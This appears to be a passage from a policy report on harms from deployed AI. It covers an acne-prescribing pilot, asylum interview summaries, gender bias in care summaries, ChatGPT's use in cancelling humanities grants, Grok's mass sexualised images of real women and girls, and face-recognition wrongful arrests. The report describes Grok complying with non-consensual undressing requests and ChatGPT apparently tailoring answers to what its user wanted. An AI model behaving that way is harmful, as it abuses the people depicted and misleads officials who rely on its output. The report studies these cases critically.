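Utah is trying a much narrower kind of medical AI. In October 2026, it let the company Nolla Health use AI to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review the AI's decisions after they are made, and from then on they check a weekly sample.

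The pilot specifies the condition, the permitted treatments and who checks the output, as a defined use should. The short list of treatments is probably the strongest protection. The AI can prescribe creams and gels, which can irritate the skin, but not isotretinoin, an acne capsule that can cause severe birth defects. This limit protects patients of every skin colour, even if nobody notices a mistake.

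The review stages protect people with darker skin less reliably. Suppose that 5% of patients have dark skin, and that the AI chooses a poor treatment for 10% of them and 5% of everyone else. About five of the first 100 patients would then have dark skin. Even a physician who recognised every poor choice would have only a 41% chance of seeing one among those five. After 500 patients, about 25 would have dark skin, and the chance of seeing at least one poor choice among them would be 93%.

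One or two bad prescriptions would not show that the AI was doing worse for patients with dark skin, though. Using the earlier formula, adjusted for groups of unequal size, reviewers would need about 290 such patients to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If 5% of patients have dark skin, the AI would have to treat about 5,800 people to reach that number. Reviewers checking a random weekly sample would gather the evidence slowly, and by the time they had enough, the AI would already be prescribing without prior approval.

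Physicians who review an AI's acne prescriptions may miss the same things the AI does. Inflammation that looks red on light skin can look brown or purple on dark skin, so a physician who has mostly seen acne on light skin may also underestimate it. Irritation from a cream can later leave dark marks that last for months, which a reviewer cannot see from the original prescription. Physicians who review only prescriptions will also miss patients who needed a prescription but did not get one from the AI.

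Most of this would be fairly inexpensive to fix. Utah could require Nolla to record skin tone, have physicians approve prescriptions for the first 100 patients with dark skin as well as the first 100 overall, and ask for photographs after two months. Physicians could also check a sample of the people the AI turned away.

Utah had already approved a more limited system from another company, Doctronic, whose AI only renews prescriptions, for 192 drugs that patients are already taking. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that physicians check its output in real time for the first 250 patients and afterwards for the next 1,000. Doctronic's list includes drugs for diabetes and depression, where a mistake could be more serious, but Nolla's AI has to decide on a treatment that no doctor has already chosen for the patient.

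### Whether a defined use would have helped

A hospital that wanted a model to sort emergency patients could prevent some of the differences that Omar and colleagues measured. Because the task is defined, the hospital could withhold irrelevant information, such as the income or sexuality of a patient with appendicitis. It could test the effect of the remaining details by changing one at a time. The model might still show bias based on details that the hospital has to include, such as an address.

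A clinic that used a model to answer patients' messages could test it on messages from its own patients, including patients with limited English, instead of inventing typing errors. The clinic would also have to test the exact model and settings it planned to use, because the opioid recommendations varied so widely. If the product were a medical device, its maker would be legally required to produce evidence that it was safe in normal use.

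A written definition of ChatGPT Health's intended use would have changed little by itself. OpenAI had already stated that the product was not for diagnosis, and people still needed to know whether to go to hospital. Either the product has to refuse such questions, which would leave some people with no advice at all, or OpenAI has to accept them as part of the intended use and test the answers on far more than four emergencies.

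## Language models in public offices: asylum interviews, care records and grants

When an official asks a language model to summarise a file, the person the file describes may never find out, whereas people who ask a chatbot about a symptom know they are using one. The official may think of the summary as paperwork.

Britain's Home Office, the ministry that decides asylum claims, has given its caseworkers two tools that use a language model. Asylum Case Summarisation summarises the transcript of an applicant's interview, which can run to 50 pages or more, for the official who will decide the claim. Asylum Policy Search answers questions about conditions in the applicant's country by finding and summarising the Home Office's policy notes. The Home Office has said publicly only that it uses a large language model. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (2026), a report by the British digital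 rights organisation Open Rights Group, identifies the model as OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the Home Office uses through Microsoft's cloud service.

### What the pilot measured

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two eight-week trials of the summariser in 2024. In the first, 60 decision-makers used it and 15 did not. In the second, 45 used it and 15 did not. Participants logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without. Those who had summaries reported spending 23 minutes (32%) less on each transcript, about 49 minutes instead of about 72.

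Technical specialists checked every summary before a decision-maker saw it and withdrew the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete. Quality reviewers later assessed a sample of the decisions. A similar share met the Home Office's standards in both groups, and the reviewers traced none of the faulty decisions to the tool. The Home Office concluded that the summariser had not affected the quality of decisions.

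That conclusion holds for a tool with its worst output removed. Specialists had taken out the summaries they recognised as seriously faulty, a check nobody makes in ordinary use, so the trial could not show what decision-makers do with such summaries.

The trial's other findings are based on small numbers, as only 26 people answered the survey whose results the Home Office used. Of these, 77% thought the summary helped them understand a case quickly, 42% thought it gave them the right amount of information, and 23% (six people) were not fully confident in it. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2025) cites a report by the news outlet Context that half of the caseworkers who tested the tool said it had given them incorrect information.

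The trial was also too small to show whether the tool affects some groups of applicants differently from others. For the most common nationality, outcomes did not differ significantly between the two groups of decision-makers. The Home Office acknowledges that it had too few cases to test other characteristics fully. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) argues that a model trained largely on English-language, Western sources may misread interviews with people whose first language is not English. This is plausible, but nobody has published the error rates by language or nationality needed to test it.

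### Checks after the rollout

The search tool reached all asylum decision-makers in July 2025, and the summariser followed in April 2026. Home Office specialists checked 203 of its summaries between April and July. According to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* (2026), 22% failed a first review, and 30 of the 56 that went to a second review failed that too.

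Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, explains how the specialists mark a summary. They score it on five criteria, but it can fail on only two: whether it is useful for getting one's bearings in the case, and whether it is factually consistent. A third criterion, relevance, covers whether the summary left out the most important facts from the interview, but a poor score on it does not by itself fail the summary.

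| | Pilot, 2024 | After the rollout, April to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | All | 203, or about 0.3% on one estimate |
| Grounds for failing one | Inaccurate, or missing information | Not useful for orientation, or a low score for consistency |
| Share that failed | 9% | 22% at the first review, 15% after the second |

Open Rights Group considers the later figures significantly worse than the pilot's. The comparison is rough because the specialists applied different standards. But the later standard looks more lenient about omissions, and more summaries still failed it. If the specialists chose the 203 at random, the true failure rate at the first review was probably between about 17% and 28%.

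The estimate of 0.3% assumes that the Home Office produced a summary for each of the roughly 70,000 cases it handled in those four months. The Home Office has not published the actual number of summaries. Caseworkers can also report bad summaries to a dedicated inbox. Illingworth found that it received seven reports in the same period. If close to 15% of summaries were faulty, caseworkers either missed nearly all the faults or did not report them.

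The promised savings have not shown up in the speed of the system either. Open Rights Group calculated that the monthly number of initial asylum decisions since April 2026 was about 42% lower than a year earlier, and that the average wait between interview and decision had grown by 29%, according to Electronic Immigration Network. Staffing, policy and the number of claims ready for decision also affect these figures, so they do not establish that the tools slowed anyone down. A 23-minute saving is in any case a tiny part of that wait.

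The sampling found errors in live use, which is evidence of the second grade. It does not show that the Home Office wrongly refused anyone because of a summary, which would be evidence of the third grade.

### How a summary enters the decision

The minister then responsible, Norris (2026), described the summariser as an aid in *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, and stated that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. A rule that kept AI out of "high-stakes" decisions might therefore not cover the summariser, because officially the caseworker makes the decision.

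A summary can still affect the outcome by changing how an official reads the evidence. Suppose an applicant tells the interviewer that soldiers came to the house in March, and came back in June after arresting a cousin. Everything in the summary is true, but it mentions only the March visit. An official who reads the summary first and then reaches the June visit on page 31 of the transcript may think the applicant has changed their story, or may skim past it. Asylum decisions often depend on whether the official believes the applicant, so an apparent contradiction can lead to a refusal.

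Officials can guard against this by reading the whole transcript, but the trial gives some reason to doubt that they read it as carefully as before, because the 23 minutes saved came from reviewing transcripts. Someone who already knows the outline of a case can read the details faster without skipping any, so Illingworth slightly overstates the problem in arguing that the summary saves time only to the extent that it replaces the record. Officials in the trial said the summary worked as a refresher, and none of those interviewed thought it had influenced a decision. But people are poor judges of what has influenced them, and nobody tested whether these officials noticed when the summary and the transcript disagreed.

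The designers left out references to the transcript to keep the pilot technically simple, so an official who doubted a sentence in the summary had to search 50 pages for its source. Alsherif and Deen (2026) add in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing for Parliament, that caseworkers have no duty to check the tools' output against the original. An official can read all the evidence, as required, without ever comparing it with the summary. The monthly quality check covers whether officials considered all the evidence, but not the summary itself.

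With the search tool, an official may read GPT-4o summaries of both the applicant's story and the situation in the applicant's country. Officials judge whether an applicant's fear is well founded partly from policy notes on the country, which already summarise other reports, so the tool produces summaries of summaries. Its design is better in one respect, because it gives references and officials still have to open the full note. In the pilot, users said it provided enough information and references for 82% of queries. The minister Anna Turley confirmed in August 2026 that the Home Office had stopped testing the tool, according to Electronic Immigration Network.

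The applicant is the person most likely to notice that the visit in June is missing, but applicants do not see the summary, although they may correct the record of their interview. According to Illingworth, Turley wrote that applicants "are not specifically told AI has been used", so a lawyer preparing an appeal has no obvious reason to ask for the summary. Open Rights Group, a campaigning organisation, commissioned the *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026), which concluded that the Home Office's use of the tools is probably unlawful, though a court might disagree. Part of the opinion concerned people's right under data protection law to correct inaccurate information about themselves.

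The Home Office could answer that its officials make many mistakes without AI. The borders inspector found that the quality of asylum decisions had declined to an "unacceptable level" as officials cleared a backlog, according to Electronic Immigration Network. That inspection covered June to December 2025, before the summariser's rollout. A good summary might well help a hurried official keep track of a long interview, but hurried officials are also the least likely to check a summary for errors.

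### Care records with the gender changed

Social workers in England also deal with long records. An older person's care record may contain years of notes on falls, medicines, visits and family arguments, and whoever decides how much help the person needs may read a summary. More than half of English councils use language models to support social workers, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Large language models used by councils in England to support social workers*.

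*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) tested whether language models summarise the same care record differently for a man and a woman. Rickman, a researcher at the London School of Economics, took the real records of 617 older people from a London council and made a version of each with only the gender swapped. For example, "Mrs Smith cannot manage the stairs" would become "Mr Smith cannot manage the stairs". Four models then summarised both versions: Llama 3 from Meta and Gemma from Google, both released in 2024, and two models from 2019, BART and T5, as benchmarks.

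As in the dialect experiments, only one detail changed, so any consistent difference between the summaries had to come from how the model handled gender. An ordinary comparison of men's and women's records would be harder to interpret, because women in care tend to be older than men and may have different illnesses, so their summaries could differ for good reasons.

The results for the two newer models were very different:

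| | Gemma (Google) | Llama 3 (Meta) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between male and female summaries | The most pronounced of the models tested | No significant difference |
| Typical pattern | "Disabled", "unable" and "complex" appeared significantly more often for men | Similar language for both |

Gemma was also more likely to leave out women's care needs or describe them in milder terms. Digital Watch's *AI tools risk gender bias in women's health care* gives an example from the study. The summary of an 84-year-old man's notes mentioned a "complex medical history" and "poor mobility". When the same notes described a woman, the summary called her "independent" despite her limitations.

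Councils provide care according to need, so words like these matter. A manager choosing between one and two visits a day might reasonably choose one for a woman whose summary calls her independent. The manager would not be discriminating knowingly, and might never have met her. The woman would also struggle to challenge the decision, because she could not compare her summary with the one the model would have written for a man.

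Rickman's experiment measured only the summaries. It belongs to the first grade of evidence, a disparity in a test, though it used real records, which makes it more realistic than most tests. To establish that women lost care, a researcher would have to find out which models councils use, whether social workers correct the summaries, and how many hours of help people then receive. A social worker who visits a woman every week may ignore a summary that calls her "independent".

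According to Digital Watch, Google replied that Gemma was by then in its third generation, so the results may not apply to the current version. In LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (2025), Rickman calls for all such systems to be "rigorously tested for bias".

Llama 3 and Gemma are both general-purpose models and summarised the same records, so generality alone cannot explain the disparity. A council that had compared them could have chosen the fairer model. However, the experiment does not show whether Llama 3 treats ethnic groups as evenly.

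### One question about 1,162 grants

In the asylum and care cases, an official could still read the file that had been summarised. In 2025, US officials reduced descriptions of humanities grants to a yes or no and a short explanation.

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds scholars, writers, museums and universities. In January 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to end programmes associated with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). NEH staff first sorted Biden-era grants by how closely they seemed to relate to the subjects of this and similar orders. Staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body then led by Elon Musk, did their own review and listed grants to cancel, according to *Court strikes down grant terminations driven by DOGE review process* (2026), an account by the law firm LCW.

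*Important Win in NEH Lawsuit*, by the American Historical Association, one of the organisations that sued, lists court exhibits that show how part of that review worked. Justin Fox, a member of DOGE, made a "Detection List" of keywords that included "gay", "indigenous", "tribal", "melting pot" and "equality", and used it to find what he called the "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". He also submitted the descriptions of 1,162 grants to ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to reply factually in less than 120 characters, beginning with "Yes" or "No" followed by a brief explanation.

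The wording of the question made "yes" an easy answer. A history of school segregation relates to equality whatever its author thinks of today's diversity programmes, and a dictionary of an indigenous language might too. According to Reader Supported News' *Judge Rules DOGE's Cuts to Humanities Grants Were Unconstitutional* (2026), the judge noted that DOGE did not tell ChatGPT what it meant by DEI. The model had to supply its own definition, and the 120-character limit left almost no room to explain it.

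The NEH cancelled the grants in April 2025. Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* (2026) reports that on May 7, 2026, Judge Colleen McMahon of the federal district court in Manhattan ordered the agency to reinstate more than 1,400 of them, worth more than $100 million. McMahon held in a 143-page opinion that the cancellations violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* (2026). Whether the government would appeal was unclear immediately after the ruling.

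In a passage quoted by the Authors Guild, another plaintiff, the judge also criticised the "utter lack of reasoning" behind many of ChatGPT's explanations and suggested that the model had been tailoring its answers to what its user seemed to want. Whatever the model was doing, an official who is looking for grants to cancel and gets a confident "yes" for one of them has little incentive to read the application.

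This is evidence of the third grade. Identified people and organisations lost money and had their constitutional rights violated, and a court examined the record. They were better able to challenge the decision than an asylum applicant would be, because they received letters telling them of it and had associations able to sue, but it still took them more than a year to win.

It is harder to say how much of that injury ChatGPT caused. The spreadsheet contained 1,162 grants, but the order covered more than 1,400, so the government must have cancelled at least 238 that were not in the spreadsheet. The plaintiffs' *Memo of law in support of motion for summary judgment* (American Historical Association, 2026) distinguishes the grants cancelled as "DEI" from those cancelled because the Biden administration had awarded them. The government could have identified the second group by award date, without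 using ChatGPT.

### Whether a tested use would have prevented the harm

Defining and testing the use would have helped most with the care records. A council could have specified that it wanted summaries of older people's notes for staff who allocate care, then repeated Rickman's test on its own files. The test would have shown the disparity before any social worker used Gemma, and the council might only have needed to choose Llama 3 instead.

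The use of the Home Office's summariser is already mostly defined. It has one task, one kind of document and one group of readers, and the Home Office ran a trial before the rollout. But the trial did not test whether officials who read a summary will still find what it left out, and the whole arrangement depends on this. Assessing the summaries alone, however strictly, cannot establish it. The Home Office could test it by giving officials transcripts with deliberately incomplete summaries and comparing their decisions with those of colleagues who had only the transcripts.

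A fair test would also have to look for differences between groups of applicants. Suppose 20% of summaries were faulty for applicants who spoke one language and 30% for those who spoke another. By the formula used earlier, reviewers would need about 290 summaries from each group to have a good chance of detecting the gap. The Home Office checked 203 in total. A ministry that handles thousands of claims a month could easily afford to check 580. It could also afford two cheaper measures, which are to link each sentence of the summary to the transcript and to show the summary to the applicant.

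Testing would have helped much less with the grants. DOGE could have defined DEI, allowed ChatGPT longer answers and compared them with the review NEH staff had already done. This would probably have spared some grants only remotely connected to DEI. The remaining cancellations would have been just as unlawful, because the government was punishing a point of view. PBS's *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* (2026) reports that the judge called the cancellations "a textbook example of unconstitutional viewpoint discrimination". In a passage quoted by WCPO, the judge also called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument".

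Fox's keyword list could have produced many of the same cancellations without any language model. ChatGPT made it quicker to attach an explanation to each of 1,162 grants, which may have made the review look more careful than it was. If DOGE had been required to write down its criterion first, officials and grant holders could at least have challenged it before the money stopped.

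## Grok and the sexualised images of women and girls

Grok is a general-purpose chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owned the social network X. Grok has its own account on X, where anyone could ask it a question or have it alter a picture. In December 2025 and January 2026, users had it alter photographs of real women and girls, without their consent, to show them in underwear, in bikinis or in sexual poses. Grok posted the altered images publicly, so the women could often see them for themselves.

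AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a brief from a European research organisation, reports that xAI introduced a "Spicy Mode" for adult content on Grok's own website in August 2025, and that more and more X users asked Grok to undress people during December. On December 28, Grok's account posted an apology for sexualised images of two young girls. The account also posted an admission of "lapses in safeguards", quoted in Fatimah's *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (2026). Both posts came from the chatbot's account, so they are weak evidence of what the company's staff knew.

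Grok posted many more images on X after December 31, when Musk shared a picture it had made of him in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), published in the *New York Times*, reports that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after. X had also launched an image-editing feature on December 29, so Musk's post may not explain the whole increase.

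### How many images, and how many of children

Three groups examined large samples of the images:

| Who counted | Images examined | How they sorted them | Share sexualised | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 from January 1 to 7 | Two AI models, with a selection checked by hand | At least 41% (women only) | 1.8 million in nine days |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning research group | Random sample of 20,000 from December 29 to January 8 | AI-assisted analysis | 65% (men, women and children) | 3.0 million in 11 days |
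| AI Forensics | 20,000 from December 25 to January 1 | Google's Gemini model, with 100 checked by hand | 53% (people in minimal clothing) | None |

The shares differ partly because the groups counted different things. CCDH included anyone in underwear or swimwear, whether or not the person had agreed to the picture, so its three million is not a count of non-consensual images. The lower figure, 1.8 million in nine days, has some independent support. It works out at about 8,300 an hour, and the researcher Genevieve Oh counted more than 7,700 sexualised images an hour on January 7.

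The number of sexualised images of children is much less certain. CCDH found 101 in its sample, from which it estimated a total of more than 23,000. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) repeats this estimate as a minimum, but the true total could be lower. Even if CCDH judged every age correctly, chance variation in a sample of that size would put the total anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000.

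Judging age from a picture is the larger problem. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) describes the AI Forensics sample, in which Gemini classed 2% of the images as showing someone aged 18 or younger, in any kind of clothing. Bouchaud searched those by hand and found 30 that showed girls or very young women in minimal clothing. That is 0.15% of the sample, less than a third of CCDH's rate, though most of the sample dates from before the surge. At that rate, 4.4 million images would still include about 6,600 of this kind.

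X was slow to remove even these images. Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research* reports that 29 of the 101 that CCDH had found were still public on January 15.

### Who was in the pictures

Most of the targets seem to have been ordinary people. Gemini recognised a public figure in only 6% of the AI Forensics images, and Bouchaud concludes that the rest probably showed regular users or minor influencers. CIR's *Grok'd* examined 1,625 requests for abusive images made on one day and found that 72% concerned women. Most of the children Bouchaud describes were teenagers who had posted pictures of themselves, and the large majority of these teenagers were girls.

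Some users targeted women's religion or culture. Tenbarge reports in *Grok Is Being Used to Mock and Strip Women in Hijabs* that WIRED reviewed 500 Grok images from January 6 to 9, and in about 5% of them Grok had either removed a woman's religious or cultural clothing or put her in it. Saris and modest Islamic dress were the most common examples. One picture in which Grok had removed three women's headscarves had more than 700,000 views. That 5% is only about 25 images, too few to show whether Muslim or South Asian women were targeted more often than others, but they do show that users chose these women for what they wore. According to Futurism, users also had Grok add Nazi symbols to sexualised pictures of women, including a Jewish Holocaust survivor.

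A picture of a Muslim woman with her hair uncovered may not count as sexual under the law. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor who campaigns against online abuse, told WIRED that such images may fall outside the criminal definitions of image-based sexual abuse. A nudity filter would also miss them.

This is evidence of the third grade, an injury to identified people. A sexualised picture of a real woman harms her as soon as other people can see it, even if nobody acts on it. One woman wrote to Grok on January 5, "I didn't give you my permission." Nobody has counted the women, though. The estimates are of images, and one person may appear in many of them.

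### What X and xAI changed

X first responded on January 3 by warning users that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. On January 8 or 9 (reports differ), X limited image generation by Grok's account to paying users. Verified users had made 22% of the images AI Forensics examined from before the change, and nearly all of those from after it. On January 14, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying users.

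In the AI Forensics samples from X, the share of images showing people in minimal clothing fell from about half in late December to under 10% by January 13 and 14. Most of that drop came before the announcement could have had much effect, so it's probable that either xAI had already added some safeguards or paying users were asking for different kinds of images.

The new limits did not cover Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. Nine Reuters reporters tested Grok with clothed photographs of themselves and one another, telling it that the people shown had not consented. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* reports that Grok produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts in mid-January. In 31 of those 45, the reporters had warned it that the person was especially vulnerable. In late January,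 it complied in 29 of 43 attempts. The drop from 82% to 67% could be due to chance.

Dozens of sexual deepfakes (realistic AI-made images) of celebrities and an American politician were still accessible on Grok's website in June, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026), which cites WIRED. In July, xAI sued a 67-year-old user in Texas, accusing him of using Grok to sexualise pictures of adults and children, according to 24matins' *Un utilisateur de Grok poursuivi par xAI après des demandes de deepfakes* (2026). The lawsuit fits xAI's position in January that the user is responsible.

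### What the authorities had done by December 2026

Neither the European Commission nor Britain's regulator had decided its case against X by early December, almost a year after the surge.

The Commission told X on January 8 to preserve its documents about Grok, and on January 26 announced an investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which requires the largest ones to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". AI Forensics points out that the reports acknowledged generative AI as a source of risk but did not name Grok. AI Forensics also noted in January that the Act did not cover Grok's separate website and apps, so pressure on X could leave the same abilities available there.

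A ban that the EU added to the AI Act took effect on December 2. Under the version agreed in May, companies may not sell AI systems whose purpose is to make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, or systems that lack reasonable safety measures against making them (Law Society of Ireland, *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps*, 2026). Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover (Euronews, 2026). Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new rule more than it needed to enforce its existing ones.

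French prosecutors moved earlier, starting to look into the Grok images on January 2. Police searched X's Paris office on February 3, and Musk did not appear for questioning on April 20. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reports that on May 7 the prosecutor opened a judicial investigation, which puts judges in charge, and asked the judges to place Musk, X's former chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation. The French case also covers X's algorithms and data.

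Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened its investigation on January 12. On February 3, it decided that it had no jurisdiction over xAI itself in the case, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation. British law covers what users share on a social network, including AI-made pictures, but not every chatbot that people use alone. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) records that on October 14 Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. It had found that accounts with no age check could see some pornography on X, which X then fixed. Ofcom had not yet issued provisional findings. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

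American states have gone furthest in court. Thirty-five state attorneys general wrote to xAI in January, and California's attorney general ordered the company to stop generating non-consensual explicit images. On November 23, Virginia and Oregon sued X Corp. and SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which had bought xAI in February. According to Le Fil IA's *Des États américains poursuivent SpaceX en justice à propos des deepfakes* (2026), a summary of a WIRED report, the states allege that the companies chose weak safeguards to draw users to a product that lagged behind its rivals. They also allege that xAI sent tens of thousands of reports to a national centre for missing and exploited children, 90% of which were too incomplete for the centre to act on. No court has yet tested these allegations.

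The US also has a federal law, the Take It Down Act, which from May 2026 requires platforms to remove non-consensual sexual images within two days of a request. It helps only after someone has found the picture, and it may not cover images that show a woman in a bikini or without her headscarf.

Governments in Asia acted fastest. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok on January 12, and the Philippines blocked it too. Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks after X announced its restrictions. India was among the first countries to open an investigation.

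### Was the open-ended design to blame?

The case for blaming Grok's lack of a defined use starts with xAI putting it on X, where the same chatbot answered questions, made jokes and altered photographs in public replies to other people's posts. The altered picture appeared where the woman and her followers would see it, whereas someone using a photo editor at home must go to some trouble to humiliate a stranger. Imran Ahmed, who runs CCDH, told the *New York Times* that earlier tools for undressing people had never had this distribution, ease of use or integration with a large platform.

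X's risk reports support this view. A company that had written down what Grok was for on X and whom it could affect would have had to consider the people in the photographs, most of whom had not asked Grok for anything.

The Reuters test is the strongest evidence against it. The reporters gave identical or nearly identical requests to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three refused every one. These systems are as general as Grok, and their providers had not limited them to a defined use either. The test was small and does not prove that the three never produce such images, but the difference between their compliance rate of zero and Grok's 82% is too large to be due to chance.

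Grok's record supports the same conclusion. It was still a general-purpose system in January, but the share of pictures on X showing people in minimal clothing fell by about four fifths. Vergnolle cites a report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. By one estimate, Grok had 83.5 million monthly users at the end of that year. AI Forensics adds that users did not need to bypass any safeguards, so the company could have foreseen the abuse.

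A model cannot tell from a photograph whether the person in it has agreed to have it altered, and the same swimsuit picture is harmless if a woman asks for it herself. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about context therefore seems to apply to such pictures of adults. A defender of xAI might make this argument, but Reuters reporters told Grok that the people in the photographs objected, and it usually made the pictures anyway. When a provider doesn't know whether the person has agreed, it can refuse to put real people in revealing clothing, as X eventually did, although some people then cannot have such pictures of themselves.

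"Nudify" apps, which make clothed people look naked, are even harder to reconcile with the idea that a narrow use is a safe one. Such an app has one task and an obvious setting, and its maker could measure its accuracy as carefully as that of a face-matching system. But the better it performed, the more harm it would do, which fits Khlaaf's warning that a system can work as intended and still be unsafe.

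By Oh's count in early January, X was generating 20 times as much sexualised deepfake material as the five largest dedicated websites together. Mr. Deepfakes, once one of the largest forums for such material, held about 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Grok posted several million images in under two weeks, although a single image is not directly comparable with a video.

Missing safeguards therefore explain why Grok made the pictures, and its place on X explains much of why there were so many. The lack of a defined use contributed mainly because nobody seems to have examined the two together. Grok's case does not show that refusals can replace a defined use elsewhere. Providers knew to block sexual deepfakes because these had been a notorious problem for years before Grok's surge, but nobody can write a similar rule against leaving the one crucial fact out of an asylum summary. Even for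 images, Reuters tested the rival systems only with requests for sexualised or humiliating pictures, and did not check whether they would remove a headscarf.

### What a defined use would have changed

A useful definition would have stated whose pictures Grok could alter and who would see the results. If xAI had limited Grok to editing users' photographs of themselves and showing them the results privately, Grok's account could not have altered pictures in public replies to strangers. Bouchaud found that when users mentioned Grok in a reply, for any purpose, they were replying to somebody else's post 97.5% of the time. X could have enforced much of this rule without relying on the model to judge consent. A looser definition, such as "editing pictures on request", would have permitted everything that happened.

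Testing would have been easy. About half the images in the late-December sample showed people in minimal clothing, so a reviewer who looked at ten would almost certainly have seen at least one such image. At CCDH's rate, a sample of about 600 images would have had a 95% chance of including a sexualised image of a child. Grok posted about that many images every two minutes during the surge.

But xAI hardly needed a formal test to find a fault this visible, and it had already chosen to offer adult content. A definition of Grok's intended use written by the company alone might have allowed more of it. To protect the women in the photographs, someone with the power to stop the release would have had to reject any use that included undressing people without their consent. The definition would also have had to cover Grok's app and website, because users whom X turned away could otherwise have made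 the same pictures there.

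## Narrow systems with a defined use that harmed the same groups

The intended use of a "nudify" app is harmful, so nobody would expect defining that use to make the app safe. Narrow systems with a legitimate task are a harder test of the idea that defined uses make systems safe. Police use face recognition to find suspects, American hospitals have used an algorithm to find patients who need extra care, and Dutch officials used a risk model to find faulty applications for childcare benefit. All three have harmed people from groups that general-purpose systems also harm.

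### Face recognition and wrongful arrests

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial products that label a face as male or female. Gebru later co-wrote the argument that nobody can properly test an undefined system, and this earlier study is a good example of how to test a defined one. The researchers collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and sorted them by sex and skin type. The percentages that each product mislabelled were:

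| Product | All faces | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

All three products did worst on darker-skinned women. Poor photographs from the African parliaments could have explained part of the gap, so the researchers also looked at South Africa alone, where the pictures were as sharp as the European ones. Every mistake Microsoft's product made there was on a darker-skinned woman.

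Police want to identify faces, which is a different task from labelling them male or female. In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 face recognition algorithms. When comparing two photographs of different people, many algorithms wrongly declared a match 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. In searches of a large database, Black women had the highest rates of false matches.

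Suppose that an algorithm wrongly matches one in a million pairs of white men and ten in a million pairs of Black women. If police compare a picture of an unknown white man with photographs of a million other white men, they should expect about one false match. If they compare a picture of an unknown Black woman with photographs of a million other Black women, they should expect about ten. Even at the lower rate, the police would have an innocent man to investigate, and he would probably look a lot like the suspect.

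The differences have since narrowed. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* reports that the top-ranked algorithms now show very small differences between groups in NIST's tests, although most of the algorithms NIST has tested showed some bias. A police force benefits from this only if it uses one of the better algorithms.

By September 2023, at least five Black people had sued American police over false matches and wrongful arrests, according to Fortune (2023). In April 2026, Yu and Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) listed 14 people whom police had wrongly arrested after a false match, most of them Black. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives a different count, at least nine as of March. A later lawsuit in Kentucky concerns the arrest of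 Alain Vizcay Osorio, who is not on the ACLU's list.

These arrests belong to the third grade of evidence, injuries to identified people, but they do not give an error rate for each group. To calculate one, researchers would need to know how many searches the police ran and whom they were looking for. Black Americans may appear more often in police photograph databases because police arrest them more often, which would expose them to more false matches even if the algorithm were unbiased. Some of the more recent cases involve white people, including Robert Dillon in Florida and Kimberlee Williams in Oklahoma.

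### What the police did with a match

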